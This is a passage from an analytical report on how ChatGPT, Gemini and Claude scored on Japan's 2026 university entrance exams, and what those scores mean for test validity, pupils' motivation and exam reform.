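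As long as universities keep using the marks, the January scores don't change the practical reasons for doing well in the exam. Yui has as much reason to gain another 34 marks as she had before. Schools also still have the same target. In the same survey, 56.6 percent of high-school pupils said their teachers told them it was important to go to a good university, up from 50.5 percent in 2019.

The scores are more likely to hurt pupils who already doubt the point of studying. In the 2025 survey, the share of younger children who thought there would be no need to study if generative AI advanced ranged from 21 percent in the fourth year of elementary school to 28 percent in the last year of junior high, according to VIEW next's edition for education boards. Among junior-high pupils who thought this, 79 percent did not feel like studying, compared with 60 percent of the others. In the last three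 years of elementary school, the figures were 72 and 49 percent.

Children who already dislike studying may be more willing to believe that AI will make it unnecessary, so this isn't proof that AI is draining children's motivation. The difference in study time was also small. Outside homework and cram school, junior-high pupils who saw no need to study still studied for 26 minutes a day, compared with 30 for the others. In elementary school, the figures were 18 and 23 minutes.

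AI cannot be the main cause of the longer decline. High-school pupils' study time outside lessons, including homework and cram school, fell from 120 minutes a day in 2021 to 97 in 2025. The largest one-year drop, eight minutes, came between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Some of the decline may be due to changes in the survey. Benesse collected answers on paper until 2020 and only online from 2022, and the response rate among high-school families fell from 65 percent in 2019 to 46 percent in 2025. Nearly all the reasons for studying became more popular over the same period, including opposite ones such as curiosity and fear of a scolding, which suggests that the new format or the different mix of families affected the answers.

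All these answers date from before January 2026, so they reflect pupils' mood before the news, not their response to it. Washinmura's *Approximately 30% of High School Students Feel School Subjects Are Useless for Society* (2026) reports a later poll by Wakamono Research, a marketing site, in which nearly 30 percent of high-school pupils doubted the practical value of what they were learning. That poll covered school subjects in general and has no earlier round for comparison, so it cannot show whether the AI scores made any difference.

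In July, Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, proposed a programme for education centred on motivation. Uenoyama's slides for the education ministry, *AI時代において重要となる教育とは* (2026), describe AI as a highway to knowledge that is open only to people who want to use it. Uenoyama argues that simply having knowledge is losing its relative value, so education should mainly aim to increase the total amount of motivation. The evidence includes company founders, who cannot learn most of the skills they need in advance and have to pick them up as they go.

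Founders are unusual in that they can learn things as the need arises, whereas future nurses and structural engineers have to learn a great deal in advance. But if Uenoyama is right that motivation now matters more than ever, reformers should be careful with entrance exams. Nearly four-fifths of high-school pupils study because they want to get into the university of their choice, and some of them might study less if getting in no longer depended on an exam. It is just as reasonable to worry that pupils who study only to get into university will stop once they have their results.

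### A perfect ranking of the wrong skill

The critics' best reply accepts that the exam still ranks students correctly, but argues that preparing for it can still waste their teenage years. A company in 1960 that hired clerks by testing how fast they could add columns of figures would have faced a similar problem after buying calculators. The test would still have identified the fastest adders, but the company would no longer have needed them, and it might even have been turning away people who would have been better at the remaining work.

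Hideki Aikawa made a version of this argument in Toyo Keizai on 19 August, under a headline about the crashing value of a high deviation score. He wrote that companies and universities no longer think highly of people who can produce the right answer quickly, and have a new standard for who counts as clever. Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University, had already compared AI's exam results to a calculator's speed at sums and concluded that people should not compete with AI in the same areas, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *ChatGPT đạt điểm cao nhất trong kỳ thi tuyển sinh*.

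Aikawa's "no longer" was premature as a description of universities in 2026. They had just used the January scores to help choose their students, and at the most sought-after ones a low score could still keep an applicant out of the second-stage exam. The claim is harder to dismiss as a view of what universities should value, especially when it comes to speed. If the informatics paper became harder partly because it asked for more answers in the same hour, then candidates earned some of their marks by being quick, and quickness at questions with known answers is what AI provides most easily.

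The calculator story is an incomplete comparison, because the company wanted the sums, whereas a university wants students who can follow its courses. The exam may be a good guide to that even if nobody needs the answers. To do well, a candidate has to read long passages accurately, remember several years of material and keep studying when the work is dull. First-year students need these abilities whether or not they use a chatbot. Endo's advice from the previous autumn supports this, since people who cannot read closely or handle figures will struggle to question what an AI tells them.

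So the third step of the argument against the exam, that people gain nothing from being able to do what a machine does cheaply, is wrong about any skill that people need in order to learn something else or to check the machine. It may well be right about other skills. ChatGPT's score of 97 percent cannot show which skills it is right about, because the score contains no information about what happens later to people with high or low marks. A university could find out by comparing the January marks of the students it admits with how they do on courses where everyone is free to use AI. If the marks no longer predicted performance on those courses, that would prove the critics right.

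## March 2026: question-by-question results and what the exam measures

On 17 March 2026, Obunsha published the share of candidates who answered each question correctly in 19 Common Test subjects. The figures come from the National Center and cover everyone who sat each paper. They range from 2.68 percent, for one item in Mathematics I and A, to 96.66 percent, for one item in Japanese. They provide the human data needed to check whether people and AI with the same total mark did well on the same questions, but news reports of LifePrompt's test gave only totals.

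### What people found hard

Five of the seven lowest rates were in the first mathematics paper, all at or near the end of a long, multi-part question. In the third question, on the properties of geometric figures, the share of correct answers fell at every step, from 76 percent to 58, 40, 28, 23, 12 and finally 6. Later parts usually build on earlier ones, so a mistake in the third step can make the next four answers wrong too. Obunsha also suspects that very few candidates reached the last items, so many of the 94 percent who didn't get the final step right may never have tried it.

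The item that only 2.68 percent of candidates got right was worth four marks and came at the end of a 20-mark trigonometry problem. Fumihiko Kimura, a Kawaijuku teacher who analysed the paper for the publisher Keirinkan, classed the problem as *marunage*, roughly "leaving it all to someone else", because candidates have to retrace a line of reasoning or find their own approach with almost no guidance. Candidates averaged 9.1 of the 20 marks on the trigonometry problem, compared with 6.9 out of 10 on the more traditional problem about sets and logic just before it. About 9,200 of the 343,000 candidates got the last item right. Even if all of them were in the strongest fifth, about 87 percent of that fifth would have got it wrong. The item can therefore separate the very best candidates from good ones, but it is almost useless for ranking the rest.

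ChatGPT earned full marks on the paper, so it got the trigonometry question right. A person's correct answer is evidence of speed and steady concentration as well as skill in trigonometry, because the person had to finish the earlier parts accurately under time pressure. A model does not tire or panic, so its correct answer is evidence only of mathematical skill.

Other questions were hard because they misled people. In the classical Chinese part of the Japanese paper, only 17.48 percent of candidates answered one question correctly. If it had the usual four or five options, random guessing would have done better, so a wrong option must have looked right to many candidates. In informatics, only 10.23 percent got one item right, while ChatGPT got full marks in that subject too. People and models may make mistakes on different questions.

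### Validity, and what equal scores can hide

The validity of an exam score depends on what someone concludes from it. If a pupil scores 91 in geography, a teacher can reasonably conclude that the pupil will cope with maps that were not on the exam, because the teacher has known many pupils with similar marks and the skills tend to go together in people. Nobody has comparable experience with models that score 91, so the same conclusion about a model needs separate evidence.

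*Position* (2025) identifies two problems with evaluating AI on human tests and urges researchers to stop. First, test designers work out how hard each question is by trying it on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and those difficulty ratings may not apply to a language model, which is outside that population. Second, the trait behind the score may be specific to people, whose abilities develop through having a body and living among others. *Position* concludes that a model's score has no established meaning until researchers have checked what the test measures in models.

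Researchers can test whether the difficulty of a question carries over from one group to another. When it does not, they call this differential item functioning: people from two groups have the same overall ability but different chances of answering a particular question correctly. The Rasch model, one of the simplest statistical models of a test, expresses the idea in a formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

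A candidate with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0. If the same question has a difficulty of 2 for another group, a candidate from that group with the same ability has only a 27 percent chance. A group that is better at everything has higher ability, while the difficulties stay the same. ChatGPT's high total is therefore not in itself a sign of differential item functioning.

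The 2026 exam provides a real example among human candidates. One civics paper combines the basic course with ethics, and another combines it with politics and economics. The first eight questions have the same answers and marks in both papers, so they are almost certainly the same questions. The table shows the last four of these eight.

| Question | Marks | Correct, ethics candidates | Correct, politics and economics candidates |
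|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 57.9% | 40.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| 8 | 3 | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Score rate for all four | 13 | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The two groups did equally well overall, but the ethics candidates were 17 points ahead on question 5 and 19 points behind on question 7, probably because the groups had studied different things. A proper analysis would match individual candidates by score instead of comparing group averages, but gaps this large are hard to explain otherwise. Since two groups of Japanese teenagers can differ this much with equal totals, a teenager and a language model with the same total can differ much more.

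### Which questions the models missed

News coverage of LifePrompt's test describes the models' errors only in general terms, without identifying the questions. In geography, however, every question was worth three or four marks and ChatGPT lost nine, so it must have missed three questions worth three marks each. It must therefore have answered all ten four-mark questions correctly, including question 23, which only 26.22 percent of candidates got right, the lowest rate in the subject.

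Most candidates answered 16 of the 20 three-mark questions correctly. ChatGPT's three errors could all have been among the other four, in which case it struggled with broadly the same questions as people did. Otherwise, it answered the hardest question in the paper correctly and missed one that most candidates got right.

By the same arithmetic, Gemini, with 82 marks, missed five or six of the 30 geography questions, and Claude, with 72, missed seven to nine. Some of the models' mistakes involved the colouring of prefectures on a map. A pupil who knows the geography would seldom lose marks by misreading a colour, but reading the map correctly may be the hardest part of the question for a model.

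In Japanese, ChatGPT lost about 20 of the 200 marks. No question was worth more than eight marks, so it missed at least three of the 36 questions. Human candidates did best on the second section, normally a passage of fiction with questions about what the characters feel and why, where they earned 69.9 percent of the marks. They did worst in classical Japanese, with 45.7 percent. Satoshi Endo's explanation, that the model does not organise information in Japanese well enough, could account for errors in either section, so it does not show whether ChatGPT had trouble with the same section as the human candidates.

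LifePrompt could settle this by publishing the models' answers. Even then, one attempt by one model would be like a single candidate's answer sheet, and strong candidates sometimes miss easy questions by accident. To establish differential item functioning, researchers would need to see repeated errors on the same questions across many attempts or many models.

### The second mathematics trial

ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics in one trial of that January's questions but fell short in a separate one. Toyo Keizai's *AIも間違えた2026共通テストの問題* describes the separate trial, in which a University of Tokyo graduate student gave the questions to ChatGPT-5.2. By then, GPT-5.2 Thinking had reportedly solved every problem in the 2025 AIME, an American contest for talented high-school mathematicians.

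The two trials do not contradict each other. The first mathematics paper has 39 separately marked answers, and the two papers together have about 90. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, its chance of full marks is 0.99^39, or 68 percent, on the first paper and 0.99^90, or 40 percent, on both. Such a model would lose marks on at least one of the two papers more often than not, so a perfect score in one run is weak evidence that the next will also be perfect.

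The two trials may also have used different settings. LifePrompt used the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, while "ChatGPT-5.2" could also mean a faster version. The questions may also have been entered differently. When LifePrompt later tested the same model on the second-stage exams of two universities, it converted the questions into images, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores*. A model that receives an image may misread the symbols or diagrams before it starts on the mathematics.

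An earlier study shows how much a model's score can depend on its input. *Evaluating Local LLMs on Japanese National University Entrance Examination Dataset* (Takami, Sekine and Miyao, 2025) tested three small language models, each with about 13 billion parameters, on science questions from five years of the old National Center Test. The models received only the text, even when a question depended on a figure. All 22 physics questions from 2009 needed a figure, and the models answered between 5 and 27 percent of them correctly, while students averaged 63.55 marks out of 100. Nine of the 1993 chemistry questions needed no figure, and the best model answered six of those correctly, or 67 percent. Students averaged 58.69 on the whole chemistry paper.

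The comparison is rough because Takami and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas the student averages are weighted by marks. Nine questions is also a very small sample. The low physics score is a poor measure of how much physics the models knew, because without its diagram, a physics question mostly tests whether a model can guess what the diagram showed.

Newer products still vary widely under the same brand names. In November 2026, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reported on a Korea Times trial with 74 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. A paid version of Claude, using Opus 5.5, got all 74 right, and the free version of Perplexity got 71. The settings, timing and available tools differed between models, so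 the trial was not a fair ranking of the companies, but it does show that "ChatGPT's score" is incomplete without the version and settings.

### New questions of familiar types

GPT-5.2 could not have memorised the answers to an exam held after its launch, but it could have learned how such questions work. Yoshida, a physics teacher at Kawaijuku, found that the 2026 physics paper followed the exam's established approach, asking candidates to interpret everyday phenomena, experimental data and graphs. Candidates earned 54 percent of the marks on a question that used a smartphone as a measuring instrument, against 46 percent on the whole paper, so the unusual setting evidently doesn't explain why physics was so hard that year. In mathematics, Kimura labelled the problem on sets and logic a "Center Test type", after the exam that the Common Test replaced.

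Past exams are also easy to obtain in machine-readable form. The Todai Robot Project turned them into annotated files that note whether each question requires outside knowledge or can be answered from the passage. Takami and colleagues built their collection from these files and put it online. A developer could easily include such material in a model's training data, along with the many worked solutions that cram schools and teachers have published.

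Human candidates also practise on past papers, and this is not considered cheating. A diligent pupil may work through ten years of papers in a subject, but a model can be trained on all of them, with commentary, in every subject. In both cases, practice makes a high mark weaker evidence of the ability to think about unfamiliar problems, which the Common Test is supposed to assess. The effect is greater for the model because its training probably covered most question types.

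Researchers can look for memorisation by comparing a model's results on problems its developer has seen with its results on problems the developer has not seen. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 very difficult mathematics problems, allows this comparison because OpenAI has access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, while the research organisation Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version than the one LifePrompt used, solved 5 of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 10 of the 20 withheld problems.

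Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern. The hidden problems may be easier for models, and the numbers are small, but leaked solutions cannot explain the ten successes. GPT-5.2 Pro solved more problems overall than any other model, but it failed on two that others had already solved, so comparisons between models can depend on which questions a test contains.

### Do models find the same questions hard?

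Before a major exam, test designers often try out questions on a sample of people, which takes time and risks leaks. If language models struggled with the same questions as people, models could replace the people in these trials. Research into this possibility also provides the most direct evidence on differential item functioning between people and machines.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models with people on multiple-choice questions in reading, American history and economics. They examined how answers were spread across the options as well as whether they were correct. The larger models were far too confident, putting nearly all their probability on one option where people would have split between several. Adjusting a setting called temperature, which evens out the probabilities a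 model assigns to its answers, could make the spread more like people's. The models' results matched people's better in reading than in the other two subjects.

That last finding may not help Japan's question-setters, even though their exam relies heavily on long passages, because agreement on reading questions in one test may not extend to another. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that models can rank questions by difficulty much as people do, though how closely varies widely between subjects and tests. In one study it describes, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. Another found that smaller models sometimes resembled people more closely than larger ones. This can happen because a model that gets almost everything right makes few errors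 to compare with human ones.

Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty instead of answering it does not solve the problem. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested this with questions from a large reading and writing exam whose difficulty for people was already known. All the models had trouble recognising the hard questions, and GPT-5.4, the most advanced, tended to rate questions as easier than they were. The study warns that more capable models may treat most questions as easy. A question-setter who relied on one could set an exam much harder for 18-year-olds than intended.

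The clearest example of a model and people responding differently to a single question comes from a questionnaire rather than an exam. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had a model answer 14 items while playing invented people, and placed its answers on a scale built from real people's replies. The model treated scanning a computer for malware as far harder than people reported it to be. On most of the other items, its answers were too regular. When it played the same 200 invented people repeatedly, each one's answers varied only about a third as much as the human scale predicted. Real people with the same underlying ability are less consistent, which is partly why they are hard to simulate.

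Other researchers have asked whether a set of questions measures a single thing in a model. With people, they check whether answers to related questions are correlated, since otherwise there is little reason to add them into one score. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two earlier studies that ran this check on models with personality tests. They found arbitrary groupings of questions that did not match those in human data. Personality tests have no correct answers, so this does not show that a model's chemistry mark is equally arbitrary. Full marks on an exam at least mean that all the model's answers matched the key.

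### The case that a broad high score shows general ability

Supporters of the opposite view can start from that point. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 による科学と数学の前進* (2025) argues that better results on tests such as FrontierMath reflect stronger general reasoning and abstraction, not a narrow skill, and that these gains carry over to programming, data analysis and experimental design. OpenAI sells the model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even so, the Common Test results support it in one important respect, because classical Chinese, chemistry and economics have little content in common, and a trick that worked in one would not help in the others.

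Psychologists reason about people in much the same way. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so high marks in many subjects are better evidence of general ability than a high mark in one. ChatGPT's lowest reported score was 90 percent. Claude averaged about 91 percent but scored 72 in geography, so its average is a poorer guide to how it would do in any one subject.

Differential item functioning is not a strong objection to this argument. It concerns which questions are relatively hard for a given group, and a model can have an unusual pattern of errors yet make fewer errors than almost any human candidate. A score of 97 percent also leaves few errors to form a pattern. Toyo Keizai's claim that AI had overtaken people in the abilities the exam tries to measure was therefore sound if "abilities" means success on new questions of this kind.

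It is less secure if "abilities" means whatever allows a person who scores 97 percent to do well at university, because a multiple-choice score can't show that a model has those abilities. Only its performance on other tasks can, and the first such evidence came in April. The Straits Times reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than the top successful applicants at the University of Tokyo but earned only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history. Someone who knew only the January score, and treated the model like a human candidate, might have expected it to beat the top applicants but not to do so poorly on the essays.

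## April and May 2026: the written exams of Tokyo and Kyoto and the calls for reform

Written questions were the obvious alternative to machine-marked ones, because a written answer shows how someone reached a conclusion. The education ministry had planned to include them in the Common Test but dropped the plan in 2019. Even after that, Masaki Uto, who researches automatic marking at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, expected written questions marked by AI to spread to exams in many fields. So anyone who blamed the exam's format for the AI's success in January could point to the second-stage exams at Tokyo and Kyoto, which require written answers. If ChatGPT had failed those, reformers could have asked for more written questions.

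Kyoto's 2025 English exam, for example, asked candidates to argue in 80 to 100 words that the spread of AI will either enrich or impoverish human imagination. The answer had to include a sentence stating the claim, sentences supporting it with reasons or examples, and a sentence summing up. A candidate could argue well for either side, so no answer key could settle the question. The required structure helps markers grade consistently, but chatbots also produce that structure when asked for a short essay.

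### The scores at Tokyo and Kyoto

On 27 April, LifePrompt published results for the three models it had tested in January. It had converted the exam papers to images and again blocked web search, according to Hwang (2026) in the Dong-A Ilbo article *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아*. Teachers from Kawaijuku marked the written answers by the standards they use for real candidates. LifePrompt then added the Common Test marks, as the universities do for applicants.

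Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* sets ChatGPT's totals beside the highest marks among successful applicants.

| Exam | ChatGPT | Top successful applicant | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, sciences (out of 550) | 503 | 453 | 50 |
| Tokyo, humanities (out of 550) | 452 | 434 | 18 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 | 37 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 | 78 |

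Gemini also beat the top science applicant at Tokyo, scoring just under 497 marks. Claude did not, but Hwang reports that it cleared the lowest passing mark by more than 100 in every stream of the university.

Tokyo scales the machine-marked Common Test to 110 of the 550 marks, and its own second-stage exam carries the other 440. ChatGPT's 97 percent on the Common Test in January was therefore worth about 107 marks. The rest of its total came from the second-stage exam, roughly 397 marks (90 percent) in science and 345 (78 percent) in humanities. If the top science applicant scored at least 90 percent on the Common Test, that person earned between 78 and 81 percent on the second-stage exam, and the Common Test accounted for no more than eight marks of ChatGPT's 50-mark lead.

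ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics on both the science and humanities versions at both universities. On Tokyo's science version, which is marked out of 120, LifePrompt's 2025 test had produced a score of only 38, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Had ChatGPT scored 38 again, its total would have been about 422, well below the top applicant's. Some of the Kawaijuku teachers had also marked the 2025 answers. They recalled mistakes in the written explanations and missing steps, and found the 2026 answers much closer to model solutions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*.

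Asia News Network also quotes a company official as saying that ChatGPT did not come close to passing "last year". But Kyodo News and Hwang both report that the 2024 model failed and the 2025 model, o1, passed. The official then spoke of progress over two years, so probably meant 2024.

### The 25 percent in world history

ChatGPT's worst result became almost as well known as its best. It earned 15 of the 60 marks on the University of Tokyo's world history paper, according to News On Japan's *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Applicants of Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams*, which is based on a report by the broadcaster TBS. Kyodo News described the result more broadly, as 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects like world history.

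The markers thought that ChatGPT knew the history but connected it poorly, according to The Asia Business Daily, and some answers lost marks for being too long. Hwang adds that the models struggled to choose what to include and work out what the examiner wanted. History had also been a weaker subject than mathematics for the earlier Todai Robot, which did very well on a written mock of Tokyo's mathematics exam. Its deviation score in world history was only 51.8, according to Noriko Arai's slides for a government panel.

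The 25 percent score in world history came from one model, apparently on one attempt, so it does not show that AI in general still does poorly on history essays. Gemini scored 80 percent on the same paper and 70 percent in Japanese history, where Claude scored even higher. Gemini's total in Tokyo's humanities subjects was also higher than ChatGPT's. The 25 percent score was partly due to the answer's length, which a user could fix by asking for a shorter one.

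It is also unclear whether world history counted toward ChatGPT's total of 452. Humanities applicants to Tokyo take two papers from world history, Japanese history and geography, and the news reports do not name the two that LifePrompt used. ChatGPT earned full marks in mathematics and 90 percent in English, so if world history was counted, it must have earned about 79 percent on Japanese and the other paper combined. That fits poorly with The Asia Business Daily's report that it struggled with Japanese and history. LifePrompt may have counted Japanese history and geography instead, in which case the total leaves out world history, ChatGPT's worst result.

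### How far to trust the marking

None of the reports describes the marking as blind, and the teachers probably knew they were reading a machine's work, since they compared it with the previous year's. Some of them found that the essays lacked the subtlety and depth of a human point of view, according to *從不及格到榜首！ChatGPT拿下東大京大狀元 全面超越人類最高分*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. That criticism may be fair, but a marker might also make it of any competent, dull essay after learning that a chatbot wrote it. Knowing the author could equally have made the teachers more generous, because the mathematics answers had been so poor a year earlier.

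Kawaijuku's teachers marked ChatGPT's answers, while the University of Tokyo's own examiners awarded the human scores of 434 and 453. In the humanities exam, Japanese and the two history or geography papers carry 240 marks between them. If Kawaijuku's teachers were seven or eight percentage points more generous than the university on those papers, that alone would account for ChatGPT's 18-mark lead. The 50-mark lead in sciences is much less likely to be explained by differences in marking, because mathematics and science carry more than half of the second-stage marks there, and markers have less room to disagree about a proof than about an essay.

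A fairer test would hide the models' answers among human ones. In October 2025, Satoshi Kimura of the Kyushu Institute of Technology presented a study in which he and his colleagues mixed application documents written with AI with others and had them assessed as if for admission. Kawaijuku could similarly mix the models' answers with scripts from its own mock exams, as long as it typed them all in the same format.

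### Toshin's test in February

Nagase had already run its trial of the Tokyo exam for the Toshin cram schools. It gave the papers to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 25 and 26 February, as soon as each day's exams were over, so that the models could not find answers online. Staff entered the questions as text and only the figures and tables as images. Where a question had no length limit, they calculated one from the answer sheet, at 30 characters a line. They also wrote their own reference answers and marking scheme on the day of the exam.

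All three models scored above 80 percent in both sciences and humanities. Claude came first, at close to 90 percent, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2. All three got full marks on the humanities version of the mathematics exam. Nagase notes that applicants can get in with about 60 percent of the combined marks in a normal year.

This reverses the order of LifePrompt's science results, where ChatGPT led and Claude came last. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini, both released in February, probably explain much of the reversal. But GPT-5.2 took part in both trials and scored about 90 percent on the science papers for LifePrompt and somewhat less for Nagase. The settings, the form of the questions and the markers may also have differed. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

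Nagase's release gives more detail about what went wrong than LifePrompt's press coverage does. In one mathematics question that asked for a drawing on a plane, Claude worked out the formulas but could not draw the figure. LifePrompt's markers gave ChatGPT and Gemini full marks on the science paper, so either those models drew the figure or the markers accepted a description of it. In Japanese history, Tokyo gives candidates sources and asks them to write about the period. A good answer restates the sources in the terms that historians use, but the models tended only to summarise them. The models took one or two minutes on history and less than 20 on mathematics, for which science candidates have 150 minutes.

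Both companies stand to gain from impressive scores. Nagase used the release to advertise its AI courses, and LifePrompt's Satoshi Endo moved straight from the results to how businesses should adopt AI. But two sets of teachers, marking answers produced in different ways, put every model far above the passing mark, and the marking by both would have to be very biased for that result to be wrong.

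### Kurihara's calculator

Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, made the calculator comparison in response to these scores. Kurihara told Kyodo News that high marks are only natural because AI excels at absorbing existing data. Kurihara thinks that people are still better at creating new value, and that it is time to rethink exams that test memory and calculation.

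Masayuki Nakao, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, made a similar point in September 2023, telling the Japan National Press Club that ChatGPT would force universities to change both their teaching and their entrance exams (*ChatGPT設計作業にも役立つ 大学教育・入試も変わるか*, 2023). Nakao expected AI to remain worse than people in some respects for about five years and then catch up quickly. Rui Yoshida, also at the University of Tokyo, told educators in April 2026 that redesigning assessment was the key task in the age of generative AI.

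After the Tokyo result, the book editor Kenta Nagakura took the comparison much further. He wrote that answering questions of any kind, including by logical reasoning, was losing its value as mental arithmetic once had. He argued that asking good questions would be what counted from then on, and that Japanese schools do not teach it.

The comparison works for the parts of Tokyo's exam that require candidates to remember dates and manipulate formulas, since a machine does both more easily. It works much less well for the proofs. Suppose candidates must prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. With a calculator, a candidate can try 2, 3 and 4, get 6, 24 and 60, and become fairly confident that the claim is true. To prove it, the candidate has to notice that n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). These are three consecutive whole numbers, so at least one is even and exactly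 one is a multiple of 3, which makes their product divisible by 6. Unlike a calculator, ChatGPT can find this factorization and write out the proof.

Absorbing existing data also cannot be the whole explanation, unless "data" includes methods that a model can apply to new problems. Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that AI models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The contest sets new problems every year and requires proofs.

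Masao Ueno, the president of Meiji University, contrasted AI with dogs in an essay for the May issue of a private universities' journal. He wrote that people have lived beside dogs for more than 10,000 years, and that dogs are clever in their way but will never explain why the sky is blue. AI, in his view, is a kind of neighbour people have never had. This comparison is less reassuring than the one with a calculator, and it fits the exam results better.

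Calculators also seem to have affected learning differently from chatbots. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics and found that they did not hinder the development of pupils' skills, even when pupils were tested without them. Chatbots can harm learning. Yoshida's teaching materials cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave step-by-step hints instead of answers, or without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students given only hints did about as well as those without AI. A calculator does one step of a problem, whereas an ordinary chatbot can do the whole exercise, including the part the student was supposed to learn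 from.

Kurihara's proposal to drop from exams whatever a machine does better would now remove proofs along with arithmetic, and perhaps most essays too, since Gemini scores 80 percent in world history. Designing exams around the machine's remaining weaknesses would not work either, because those weaknesses do not last. Written mathematics would have looked like a safe choice in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT earned 38 marks out of 120, but a year later it was ChatGPT's best subject. Japan revises its curriculum guidelines only about every ten years, so schools could not keep up with such changes.

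The Tokyo result is poor evidence for Kurihara's claim that Japanese exams reward memorising too much, though the claim may still be right. The markers thought that ChatGPT knew plenty of world history, but they gave it 15 marks out of 60. It would have scored higher on an exam that rewarded mainly memory.

### Ito's defence and the value of knowledge

The teacher Gaichi Ito takes the opposite side, arguing that entrance exams give people shared basic knowledge they would not otherwise acquire. This assumes that knowledge is still worth remembering when people can get it from a phone. There is good research on that question, most of it older than chatbots.

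Recht and Leslie (1988) gave 64 American junior-high pupils a description of half an inning of baseball. Half of the good readers and half of the poor readers knew a lot about baseball, and the rest knew little. The pupils then acted out the play with figures on a model field and summarised what had happened. Pupils who knew the game did much better. Good readers who knew little about baseball did no better at remembering or summarising the play than poor readers who knew equally little. Reading, which looks like a general skill, thus depends heavily on knowing about the subject.

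Chess research suggests why. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The advantage came from years of play rather than a better memory in general. The master had learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which left more attention for thinking about the next move.

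Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest players of shogi (Japanese chess), describes the same thing from experience in the April 2026 issue of *Career Guidance*. Most professionals now prepare with AI. Habu writes that when an opponent plays a move they did not prepare for, it feels like being dropped from a helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there, and even experts make more mistakes. Players who have worked out the earlier moves themselves know where they are. Habu does not want people to avoid AI, and thinks those who bring their own questions to it may learn in six months what used to take five years. In an interview for the same issue, Toru Iiyoshi of Kyoto University urges students to keep ownership of their learning, which they gain by struggling with it.

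ChatGPT's world history answers show why knowledge is useful. History teachers could see that the essays contained the facts but connected them weakly. A pupil who knew no history would probably have found them convincing. Nagakura hopes that people will specialise in asking questions, but this also requires knowledge, because it is hard to ask a good question about a period one knows nothing about.

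However, the research has a limit that weakens Ito's argument. Knowing baseball helped pupils read about baseball, and the chess master did no better than an ordinary player when the positions made no sense. Facts learned for an exam help people think about those facts and closely related things, but they do not train the mind in general. It therefore matters a great deal which facts an exam requires.

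It is also doubtful how widely this knowledge is shared. Only about 17 percent of Common Test candidates took world history in 2026, and most people in each year group do not apply to sit the exam. More than half of university entrants now get in through recommendations or comprehensive selection, according to Kimura. Toyo Keizai reported in September that even the University of Tokyo will admit students to a new faculty without a written exam. If every Japanese adult is to know some world history, compulsory lessons are a better way to reach them than an optional exam.

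Bahrick and Hall (1991) tested how much school algebra American adults remembered, in some cases half a century later. People who had gone on to calculus or beyond at university had forgotten very little, but those who had done equally well at school and taken no mathematics at university had declined almost to the level of guessing. An exam can make a teenager learn trigonometry by January, but a future lawyer who never uses it again will probably forget most of it.

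Frequent tests in class may do more to help people acquire knowledge than one large exam at the end. Yoshida's materials cite a review by Black and Wiliam (1998) of formative assessment, in which teachers check what pupils have understood and adjust their lessons. It estimated the gain at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, or four to seven points on the deviation-score scale, with the largest benefits for the weakest pupils. Kingston and Nash (2011) later estimated a gain of only about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still worth having. The Common Test cannot be used this way because candidates receive their official marks only after school is over.

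Ito's best argument is therefore that many pupils would not do the work without an exam ahead of them, as the Benesse survey suggests. That is a reason to have an exam, but not necessarily one that tests recall. Questions like those in Tokyo's history papers require candidates to know the period and explain it, which ought to suit both Ito and Kurihara. Marking is still the difficulty. Nagase already sells schools an AI system that helps teachers correct English compositions and short essays, and says more than 10,000 high-school students and teachers used it in the 2025 school year. But a marking mistake matters far more in an entrance exam, where it can lose a candidate a university place, than in a practice essay.

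## Summer 2026: a harder unified exam and other ways of selecting students

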